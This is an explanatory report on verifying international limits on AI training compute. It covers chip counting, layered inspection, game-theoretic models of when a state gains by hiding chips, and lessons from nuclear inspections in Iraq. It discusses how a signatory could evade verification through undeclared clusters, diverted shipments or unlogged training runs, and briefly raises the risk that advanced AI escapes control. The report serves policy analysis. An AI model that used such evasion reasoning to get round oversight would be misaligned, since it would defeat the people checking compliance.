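# Why compute verification for AI leaks, and how the incentive to hide chips weakens it

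## How verification by counting chips is meant to work

Compute verification is a proposed way to check that states keep to an agreed limit on AI development. Inspectors would start by establishing how many AI chips a country has, where they are and what they are used for. The usual model is nuclear arms control, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and sends inspectors to check them.

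### Chips, clusters, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a high-end processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models and sold mostly to data centers. "Compute" means the processing power of such chips, or the chips themselves. Chip designs differ in speed, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing speed. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. Most clusters fill a single building, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also counts chips in several places as one cluster if they work as one system.

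In a training run, a cluster works through a large body of data, often for months, and adjusts a model until it performs well. Running the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot's users, is called inference. One answer takes very little compute compared with training, but there are so many answers that inference uses most AI compute. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, notes in the *Summary* of its verification research. Verifiers therefore have to check any claim that chips are used only for inference.

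A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or hardware above which a rule applies. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Violating a ban on runs above some number of FLOP therefore takes a minimum number of chip-hours, which inspectors can count.

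### Why chips and not data or algorithms

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. People can easily copy data and algorithms, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm as an example. A chip, by contrast, can do only one user's work at a time, its owner can exclude other users, and its speed is published. Large clusters are also hard to overlook. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

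In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare the inputs by how specialized they are and how much physical space they take up. Algorithms for large-scale AI are fairly specialized but fit on a small storage device. Electricity takes large installations, but every factory and town uses it, so accounting for it would intrude on a great deal that has nothing to do with AI. AI chips do reasonably well on both measures.

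The most advanced AI chips also come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of them, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier can therefore track nearly all new supply by watching a handful of factories.

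The last part of the case for counting chips is that nobody can train a leading model without a lot of compute. That held throughout the 2010s and early 2020s, when the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months. This part of the case is the most likely to weaken, because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer FLOP.

### Three tasks

Verifiers have to bring existing chips under monitoring, track new chips from the factory, and check what the monitored chips do. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight published proposals by these tasks and found that the proposals focus mostly on chips already under monitoring.

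Verifiers learn about existing chips mainly through declarations, in which each party reports what it owns. Inspectors then visit to count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. None of this needs new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that visits take a lot of labor and leave gaps between them, which the cameras are meant to cover. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying first on tracking chips and second on searching for secret data centers, because covert buildings may be hard to find, developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, and the chip supply chain is narrow.

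New chips are easier to account for, at least in theory. Verifiers would track each one from fabrication through packaging to installation in a monitored building, and parties would refuse to transfer chips anywhere else.

Checking how chips are used relies on what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data center logs its work, the verifier reruns a sample of that work on hardware that both sides trust, and the two then look at what remains unexplained. Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the verified log accounts for 700,000 of them. At 40% of full speed, the other 20,000 chip-hours could supply about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, the gap is too small to hide a violation by itself, but a few hundred such gaps together could hide one.

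Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips and checking use to stay workable even as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because both have a crude fallback. Parties can halt chip production, and inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building. Inspectors have no such fallback for a building that nobody has found. Successful tracking would at least stop the hidden stock from growing, so inspectors would only need to search for chips made before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten judge only technical feasibility. They do not model how countries such as the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and they acknowledge that legal and sovereignty disputes may become obstacles before technical limits do.

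### One country's declaration

An imaginary country, Arden, signs an agreement banning training runs above 10^25 FLOP. It declares 100,000 H100e in eight data centers. Inspectors visit all eight, check serial numbers and find every chip in its place. But Arden owns 106,000. A state contractor bought the other 6,000 through resellers two years earlier, and they are in a building that Arden did not declare. Every line of the declaration is true, but it omits these 6,000, and inspectors could not find them however carefully they checked the eight declared sites.

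Over the following year, suppliers ship 40,000 new chips to Arden, and 39,000 reach monitored buildings. The paperwork lists the other 1,000 as losses, but they end up with the contractor.

According to its log, one declared cluster of 20,000 chips serves a chatbot. It does, but it also spends a quarter of its chip-hours on a training run that is missing from the log. That is equivalent to 5,000 chips working full time on the training run, without any chips being moved.

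At 40% of full speed, the 6,000 chips in the unlisted building would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 48 days. The diverted quarter of the chatbot cluster would take 58 days, and the 1,000 lost chips more than nine months. If Arden could use all 12,000 chips for one run, it would need 24 days. A verifier who judged each gap separately might dismiss the lost shipment, which would be a mistake if Arden can combine those chips with the others.

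### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues arrange the same ground by what a party has told the verifier. They split the job into four subgoals, two for declared uses of compute and two for undeclared ones:

- Subgoal 1A is to confirm that declared work happened as described, for instance that a given model really came from the stated code and data.
- Subgoal 1B is to confirm that the work, honestly described, obeys the rules.
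- Subgoal 2A is to confirm that known data centers do no large-scale work beyond what they declare. Arden's chatbot cluster fails here.
- Subgoal 2B is to confirm that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Arden's contractor fails here.

If all four hold, no large-scale use of compute can break the rules. "Large-scale" in the paper means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, a definition that deliberately excludes smaller projects.

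A cheat needs to violate only one subgoal, and will pick the one with the lowest detection probability, the chance that the verifier finds an existing violation within a stated time. If a regime would catch 90% of violations under three of the subgoals and 30% under the fourth, its overall detection probability is close to 30%. Baker and colleagues add that someone could also combine small violations under several subgoals, as Arden illustrates, so they suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal at perhaps half the overall one.

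Against this they propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals.

| Layer | What it would observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records, from the chip itself, of the code, data and models it ran | Present designs are probably not robust, and replacing insecure chips could mean replacing millions |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers, for comparison with the declared work | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware next to the chips |
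| Analog sensors | Power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals, which indicate how much work the chips did | Imprecise, so a small violation fits inside the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | What staff know and choose to report | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with personnel | Contradictions and slips in what staff tell inspectors | Depends on how well people lie |
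| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and computer systems | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits and open-source research as supplements to the main layers of verification, because a determined state could get around them. They judged in 2025 that the personnel layers could offer some assurance with little preparation, while the technical layers would stay open to circumvention until after a good deal of research and testing. However, the personnel layers rely on large projects needing many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and automating AI research would reduce such numbers.

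Suppose six independent layers each have a 30% chance of catching a given violation. Together they catch it 88% of the time, since all six miss with probability 0.7^6, or about 12%. But the layers do not cover every violation equally. A network tap or a power sensor observes only the cluster it is attached to. For hidden clusters, the technical layers depend on tracking chips from the factory, or on building chips and servers that block forbidden work, and both come too late for Arden's 6,000 older chips. Apart from what old sales records can add, the contractor faces only whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence. At 30% each, these three would catch the violation 66% of the time if they were independent, but they probably fail together, because a small, well-vetted team defeats all of them.

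### Four ways to fail

Discussions of "leaks" in compute verification tend to run together four different failures.

Sales and production records can show that factories made more chips than anyone can account for, without indicating where the missing chips are.

A missing site is a building full of chips that the verifier does not know about. It often goes with missing chips, but investigators may trace chips to a company without knowing which building houses them, or spot a suspicious building without knowing how many chips are inside. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, helps only once the verifier has a site in mind. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that under an agreement the verifier would very likely know about the large clusters but might not know about small secret data centers. Researchers in those small centers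 could still develop better algorithms.

Hidden uses of known chips leave both the ledger and the map correct. Sastry and colleagues point out that detecting a data center is not enough to identify the models inside it. A developer can also rent capacity in another country, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes. The chips, the building and the owner may then all be on record while the real user is not. Work on hidden uses does little to solve the other problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes how a verifier could record a fingerprint of all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster and later match it to the declared work, but it excludes undeclared clusters from its scope.

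If the compute threshold is too high, a developer can declare every chip, keep accurate logs, and still train a dangerous model within the rules. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and proposed treaties that name a strict ceiling put it anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Better inspection doesn't fix a threshold that is too high. Lowering the threshold does, but it also makes a violation possible with fewer chips, so missing chips and sites matter more.

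### Where things stand, and the export-control analogy

As of December 2026, no international treaty limits compute. Some domestic laws, including the European Union's AI Act, impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would mean agreeing on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

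The technology is not ready to use either. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Expert estimates for verification hardware vary more widely. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, optimists expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

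There is no treaty to study, so most of the practical experience comes from export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) divide the enforcement problem into where the chips are, who has them and what they are used for. They argue that methods tested on export controls could later serve an international agreement.

A country targeted by export controls has not agreed to them, so it files no declaration, admits no resident inspectors and has no duty to help. The US agency that enforces the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has a small budget and dated technology, and it works mostly at the seller's end of the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald write that once a foreign company owns the chips, tracking them may be impractical without formal cooperation from its government, because tracking requires access to company records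 and perhaps inspections abroad. Harack and colleagues write that states also have no reliable way to learn in detail what another state's chips are doing unless that state takes part.

Smuggling figures may well overstate how many chips private smugglers would move under a treaty, since a treaty would bring declarations and inspectors. They may not overstate cheating by a government that signs the treaty, because it has its own customs service, its own secrecy laws and a large legal stock of chips to draw on. A chip that reaches a country under an export ban is evidence of a violation, but the same chip might be legal under a treaty that permits chips and restricts their use. Smuggling records reveal little about what a chip runs.

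## Theory: when hiding chips pays

A government deciding whether to hide chips has to weigh what it could do with them against what would happen if inspectors found them. Simple models of this choice show what would lead a government to hide chips, and why verifiers cannot always deter it. The payoffs in these models are invented, so nobody can use them to estimate how likely a real government is to cheat.

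### The inspection game

Suppose Arden can either keep to its agreement or build a hidden cluster. Call the value of keeping to the agreement zero. If the cluster stays hidden, Arden gains G. If inspectors find it in time, Arden gets none of that gain and loses L, which covers sanctions, lost trade and the collapse of an agreement that was worth something to Arden. With detection probability p, hiding pays when

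(1 − p)G > pL

so inspectors deter Arden only if

p > G / (G + L)

Only the ratio of G to L matters. If G equals L, inspectors need a better than even chance of finding the cluster. If G is three times L, they need more than a 75% chance, and if it is nine times L, more than 90%. Going from 75% to 90% means cutting the share of violations that inspectors miss by more than half, from a quarter to a tenth.

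Countries have no reason to hide chips if they don't want to exceed the limit. G becomes large when the limit binds, meaning that it stops countries from doing something they would otherwise do. In an open race, the 12,000 chips that Arden could use secretly would hardly matter, because a rival with a million chips could match a year of their work in less than five days. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, the same chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, fifteen times the largest run that the agreement allows. A lone violator therefore gains more when others comply more fully, because rivals that stay under the ceiling don't match its larger runs.

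L may rise too, since a violator has more to lose when the agreement is valuable. But other governments have to impose much of L, which often hurts them somewhat too, whereas the violator gets G without anyone else having to act.

### How much risk is enough

The thresholds of 75% and 90% assume a strong temptation to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), solves a more detailed game with a weaker one. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to pause frontier AI development. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and gets away with it, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time, because both then race. Deterrence requires p above 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

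Verifiers only have to make cheating a bad bet, which is the best reply to people who dismiss verification because it cannot catch everything. Still, with a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. It might cheat because its leaders care more about a lead than the model assumes, or because they misjudge the odds. Gan also acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control in the game.

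Time and money enter the game as well. Findings arrive at random, at a rate of m per month, and a finding only helps if it comes within the response window, the w months in which the other country can still act. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

m > ln(1 + G/L) / w

In this formula, halving the window doubles the necessary rate, while tripling G/L from 3 to 9 increases it by only about two thirds.

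At the start of Gan's pause, the window is 12 months, and deterrence requires about 0.032 findings per month, which gives a 32% chance of detection within the window. Neither country would pay for more than about 0.056 findings per month, because beyond that point monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth. That maximum gives a 49% chance of detection, which is more than enough for deterrence. But if the temptation to cheat were so strong that deterrence required a 75% chance, the two countries would not buy enough monitoring to deter each other.

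### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that Arden is hiding a cluster, and one visit would find a hidden cluster 60% of the time. Among 100 countries in Arden's position, 20 would be cheating, and inspectors would catch 12 of them. The other eight would get clean reports, as would the 80 honest countries. Eight of the 88 clean reports would be wrong, so one clean visit lowers the verifier's suspicion from 20% to about 9%. That helps, but few defense ministries would disband a program because of it.

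If each visit had an independent 60% chance of detecting a violation, a second clean visit would lower the suspicion to 4%, and a third to under 2%. But repeat visits often miss the same things. If half the suspected violations would be in buildings that inspectors do not know about, no number of visits to the known buildings can lower the suspicion below 11%.

Different methods should do better than repeated visits, which is the argument for the layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose. If six independent layers each miss half of all violations, together they miss 0.5^6, or 1.6%. Now suppose that in one case out of five Arden has a trick that defeats all six layers, and that in the remaining cases each layer independently misses 37.5%. Each layer would still miss half of all violations when tested alone, but together they would miss just over 20%, about thirteen times as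 many as before. A detection probability of 80% is enough to deter Arden when G is three times L, but not when it is nine times L.

Like the personnel layers, the network taps and analog sensors can fail together, although Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent". Both send their data to small trusted clusters for analysis, so anyone who corrupted those clusters could blind both. Testers would have to attack the whole stack at once to find such weaknesses.

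### Why inspectors cannot simply look harder

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why governments often cannot respond to a higher G by raising p.

Their model has two states. One could arm in secret. The other can monitor it, offer it a better settlement for staying unarmed, or take some costly action such as an attack or an arms buildup of its own. In each round the first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor still notices the attempt with probability τ. The first state will keep the deal if

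δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, W is what the first state could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it would get as punishment, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the first state could lose, either because its new arms become known or because the monitor notices the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus the cost. This is the inspection game again, played over many rounds, and the more the state would gain by arming, the higher τ has to be.

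Coe and Vaynman's second condition is that monitoring must not reveal too much. Inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn where bases are, how well the army defends them and what else is in them. If they learn enough, the monitoring state will do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses that much access. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating without exposing too many of the inspected state's secrets. If no level of monitoring does both, there is no deal, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

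Suppose the most access Arden can safely grant gives inspectors an 80% chance of finding a hidden cluster. An agreement can work if G is three times L, because the floor is then 75%, but it fails if G is nine times L, which raises the floor to 90%.

Coe and Vaynman also derive a result they call counterintuitive. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. A large G prevents a deal only when inspectors would also see other things that matter to a country's security. Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and why the great powers between the wars managed to limit battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or aircraft. Gan's game leaves out this security risk and counts only the resources spent on monitoring.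 If the risk were included, the two countries would accept less monitoring than they do in the game.

Better monitoring technology can make agreements easier or harder to reach. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, sensors that work from outside a country's borders make agreements easier, because they need no consent and reveal only what the rival could already see. Tools that work inside a facility help only if the inspected state can confirm what they collect. That state may find a powerful sensor it cannot check less acceptable than a crude one it can, and the other side may have to reveal how the powerful sensor works to convince it.

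### Data centers that also serve commerce and the military

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Nearly every technology does to some extent, so calling one dual-use does not show whether states can control it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI, together with Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's account of dual-use technologies, which describes them by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how far the technology is woven into the economy and the armed forces. A missile silo is easy to identify as military because it looks like nothing else. A fermenter is harder to classify because it could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets.

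Both properties fit into Coe and Vaynman's model. If a technology is hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look more closely, which raises the minimum amount of inspection an agreement needs. If it is highly integrated, inspectors also see more that is unrelated to the agreement, which lowers the maximum a state will accept. The prospects for an agreement are worst when a technology has both problems.

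Daley places large AI clusters uneasily between silos and fermenters. It makes more sense to classify the rule than the building, because the same data center can be easy or hard to inspect depending on what the agreement limits:

| What the agreement limits | How inspectors would recognize a violation | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | By counting, once they know the sites | Where the sites are and how large |
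| Size of training runs | From logs, network traffic or rerun samples | Training methods, model weights, the pace of research |
| Military uses of AI | By examining the work itself | Military plans and capabilities |

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is mild in the first row. A list of data centers could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The trade-off is much worse in the second row. Daley notes that a monitor checking the size of a run might also discover how quickly a state can mobilize compute and which facilities do national-security work. The theory understates the danger in one respect. Inspecting a missile base may reveal how to attack the missiles, but an inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model itself.

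The theory may be too pessimistic in another respect. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do the least harm where civilian firms own the sites, the sites play no part in security, and a free press has already reported much of what there is to know. Some commercial data centers nearly fit this description, unless a defense ministry rents space in them. Others do not, so one party to an agreement could have far more to hide than the other, even if both have the same number of chips.

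An agreement could instead limit something easier to see. Baker and colleagues observe that if a rule only caps how many chips a country owns, the verifier must check for undeclared clusters but can ignore what the declared ones are doing. But such a cap also stops harmless work. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have made tank limits easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. They leave such bargains for further research because their model does not include the cost to the civilian economy.

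*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), proposes instead that states keep the clusters that train such systems apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training clusters without seeing the military ones. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. But most chips that run models can also train them, so a military cluster closed to inspectors would be a good place to hide a training run. If Arden kept 10,000 H100e in one, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

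Engineers are also working on privacy-preserving checks, which would confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible. Daley considers it conjecture that these checks would hold up against a state. Even yes-or-no reports, collected over months and combined with data on power use, satellite images and hiring, might show how fast a laboratory was running experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival could extract from the stored records using the AI available five years later.

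### After detection

So far L has been a given. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He considered four such consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further.

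Restoration takes away the violator's advantage but adds no penalty, so the violator loses only the agreement. Punishment works the same way in Gan's game, where the injured country goes back to racing and L is just the difference between cooperation and a race. The governments most likely to cheat are those that never valued the agreement much, and they have little to fear from losing it.

The following year Iklé asked, "after detection—what?" In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Roberts (2001) described this as the fundamental question about compliance. It also came up in the White House, in a memo from Clark (1983) to President Reagan. The subject line began *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* and ended "So What?", and the memo came with a senator's article about Soviet noncompliance.

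If other states punish only half of the violations they discover, the expected L is halved, and verifiers would have to become much better at detection to compensate. Where G was three times L, it is now six times the expected L, and the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 75% to 86%. Where G was nine times L, the needed probability rises from 90% to 95%.

Late detection deters less than early detection. If Arden finishes its training run and copies the model before anyone finds the cluster, it keeps G even if it is later caught and loses L. Its expected payoff is then G − pL, so deterrence requires p to be above G/L. If G is larger than L, even certain detection would not deter Arden. Other states can seize chips, but they have no reliable way to get back every copy of a model. Daley writes that a regime that finds a run only after the developer has copied the model informs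 other states too late to serve as a warning. Arden's 12,000 chips would need 24 days to reach the ceiling, so a yearly inspection could easily come too late.

Gan calculates how slow responses shorten the life of an agreement. During the pause both countries stop advancing but keep installing chips, so a secret program that starts later has more compute. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. As this catch-up time shrinks, deterrence takes more monitoring, and at month 18.9 it costs more than the countries would pay. If the leader needs one month after a finding to restart its own program, deterrence reaches that limit at month 14.8. If it needs two months, the limit comes at month 10.9. These dates depend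 on the chosen payoffs and on treating a temporary lead as decisive. Gan notes that in the model a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would lose its lead but still reach the final milestone first.

Punishing a violator also harms the punisher. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks as possible punishments, and hope that governments would never have to use them. These threats deter Arden only if it believes governments would carry them out.

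### How the incentive wears a regime down

An agreement that deters cheating in its first year may not deter it in its fifth. Nobody has observed a compute treaty over several years, so the argument below is based on incentives, but each step assumes only ordinary behavior.

Evaders learn faster than inspectors. A contractor who diverts a few hundred chips undetected learns that the route works, while the verifier receives a clean report and learns almost nothing. The next diversion can be larger, and Arden's estimate of the detection probability gradually falls below the one in the verifier's reports.

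Even honest hosts have reasons to restrict access, because each visit exposes more as their data centers take on more commercial and military work. Daley describes a loop in which fear of espionage leads a host to share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance, so the other side demands more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better monitoring tools can speed up the loop, because they are also better for spying. Opponents of an agreement can also use the doubt about compliance. How much verification is "adequate" is a political judgment, so they can describe one more way around the agreement and call it unverifiable.

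An inspection can also raise an alarm without proving a violation. Suppose 2% of inspected sites hide a violation, and inspections raise an alarm at 60% of those sites and 5% of honest ones. Inspecting 1,000 sites would then produce 12 real alarms and 49 false ones, so a government that punished every alarm would be wrong about four times out of five. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make deals harder to sustain, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. But if the government punished no alarms, violators would learn to keep their violations ambiguous.

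Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate the site more closely, then demand more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases ask the host to switch off clusters during the investigation. States could also impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that repeated ambiguous violations would not go unpunished. This is sensible, but a shutdown only stops clusters that the verifier knows about, and each escalation requires more of the access that the host has become reluctant to give.

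Small losses of this kind add up. Suppose inspectors have an 85% chance of finding a violation, and G is three times L, so they need a 75% chance. If a third of findings go unpunished, they need 82%, and the regime still holds. It also holds if hosts restrict access and detection drops to 78%, as long as every finding is punished. If both happen, the regime fails because inspectors need 82% but have only 78%.

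Suspicion alone can lead a country to cheat, even one that wants to comply, because in Gan's game racing is better than waiting if the rival is secretly advancing. How much suspicion it takes depends on the chance of timely detection. Under Gan's payoffs, with a 45% chance of detection, a country does best to comply as long as it puts the chance that its rival is cheating below about 57%. With a 35% chance, it does best to start its own secret program once its suspicion passes 21%. At 32%, the minimum needed for deterrence, any suspicion is enough. So a regime with just enough monitoring works only between countries that already trust each other. A hedge, such as a reserve of undeclared chips, also looks just like cheating to the other side, and finding it would confirm their suspicion.

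### Fear of AI as a reason to comply

The analysis so far assumes that a successful hidden project benefits the state that builds it. Many people who favor a treaty think that advanced AI could escape control and harm everyone, including its builder. If governments came to believe this, G would shrink. Gan's formula gives a lone secret program a 20% chance of catastrophe. If that rose to 34% and nothing else changed, a successful breakout would be worth no more than compliance, and inspectors would have nothing to deter. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that when a treaty is worth this much, states should be willing to reveal some sensitive information to get it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, fear of catastrophe reduces the transparency needed to deter cheating and increases the transparency states will accept.

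The argument holds only if governments fear this danger, and expect it from their own project as much as from a rival's. A government that trusts its own engineers to avoid it will still expect to gain from hiding chips.

Fear of catastrophe also weakens the threat of punishment. In Gan's game, that threat is a return to racing, and a country that considers a race suicidal will not carry it out. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the threat is no longer credible once the chance that a race ends in catastrophe exceeds about 53%. In another of Gan's scenarios, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 2.3% in a compliant pause. The leader would rather let the follower cheat than race it, so at first no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but by month 10.4 the necessary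 monitoring has become too expensive. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

That squeeze arises partly because the injured country in the game can only race or wait. Real governments can also use the other penalties Baker and colleagues list, some of which, such as sanctions, punish a violator without restarting the dangerous work. An agreement can also give its members more to lose. In Gan's model, if both countries commit to the same amount of safety research while they comply, cooperation becomes safer and cheating less tempting. In the main example, the agreement then holds until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

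## The record of earlier arms control

Governments have spent a century checking limits on one another's weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, searched the nuclear part of that history for lessons about AI and found reason for "qualified optimism". The cases below support some of that optimism, mainly where inspectors knew which buildings to visit.

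### Iraq

Iraq has belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) since 1969. Members without nuclear weapons agree never to make them, to declare their nuclear material, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha research center, where Iraq had declared two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), one of the later inspectors, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq ran part of a secret weapons program in the neighboring buildings.

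The declared material was where it should have been. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to use some of it for a bomb, but coalition bombing happened to destroy equipment the plan needed. The real gap was in what Iraq had not declared. It had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium, an enrichment plant at Tarmiya with a duplicate in progress, and a team designing a weapon. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain an explosion. A United Nations document from 1991 records Iraq's admission that it had studied one enrichment method from 1982 to 1987, so secret work had gone on for about nine years by then.

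Iraq's nuclear program was exposed only after the country lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to make a full declaration and admit inspectors, and Iraq replied that it had no weapons-usable material. The first team arrived in mid-May and found bombed buildings that someone had already stripped. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far larger than such a factory would need. Soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium.

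The second team looked for the magnets. Guards kept it out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team arrived at the next camp unannounced. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles. Iraq declared its enrichment work on July 7, less than eight weeks after the first inspection began. It admitted to weapons research only in October, after another team had seized documents in Baghdad and spent days in a parking lot refusing to hand them back.

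Eight weeks is quick, but these inspectors had aerial photographs, intelligence tips and a Security Council mandate imposed on a defeated country. Arden's inspectors would have only the information and authority its treaty gave them.

#### The 1990s

Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate reported that by July 1997 the IAEA had sent 34 teams and carried out 573 inspections (*Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687*, 1997). Iraq still hid parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological weapons program for years. According to Coe and Vaynman, the hidden work came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

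After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators established that Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. Yet Iraq had continued to obstruct inspections, almost always at places such as Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office hid weapons work, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. This was an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security. Senior American officials wrongly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, though it was a reasonable guess given Iraq's record.

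More inspections might not have settled the matter. The IAEA warned in 1998 that some uncertainty was inevitable in any countrywide search meant to prove the absence of things that are easy to hide or disguise.

A short gap in inspections matters more for compute than it did for uranium in Iraq. IAEA inspectors were out of the country for 23 days in the fall of 1997. The United Nations press release *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities* (1997) reports that they carried out more than 40 inspections on their return to restore the basis for monitoring. A state without an enrichment plant can make little progress toward a bomb in 23 days, but Arden's 12,000 chips, if already connected, could nearly finish a training run at the treaty ceiling in that time.

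#### Stronger powers, six years later

The original inspection agreements covered only declared material, and Baker collects several explanations for this. Negotiators around 1970 expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought that few countries could build a complete fuel cycle, and doubted that any government would let inspectors roam its territory. Iraq's secret nuclear program proved the first two assumptions wrong and made governments more willing to accept such inspections.

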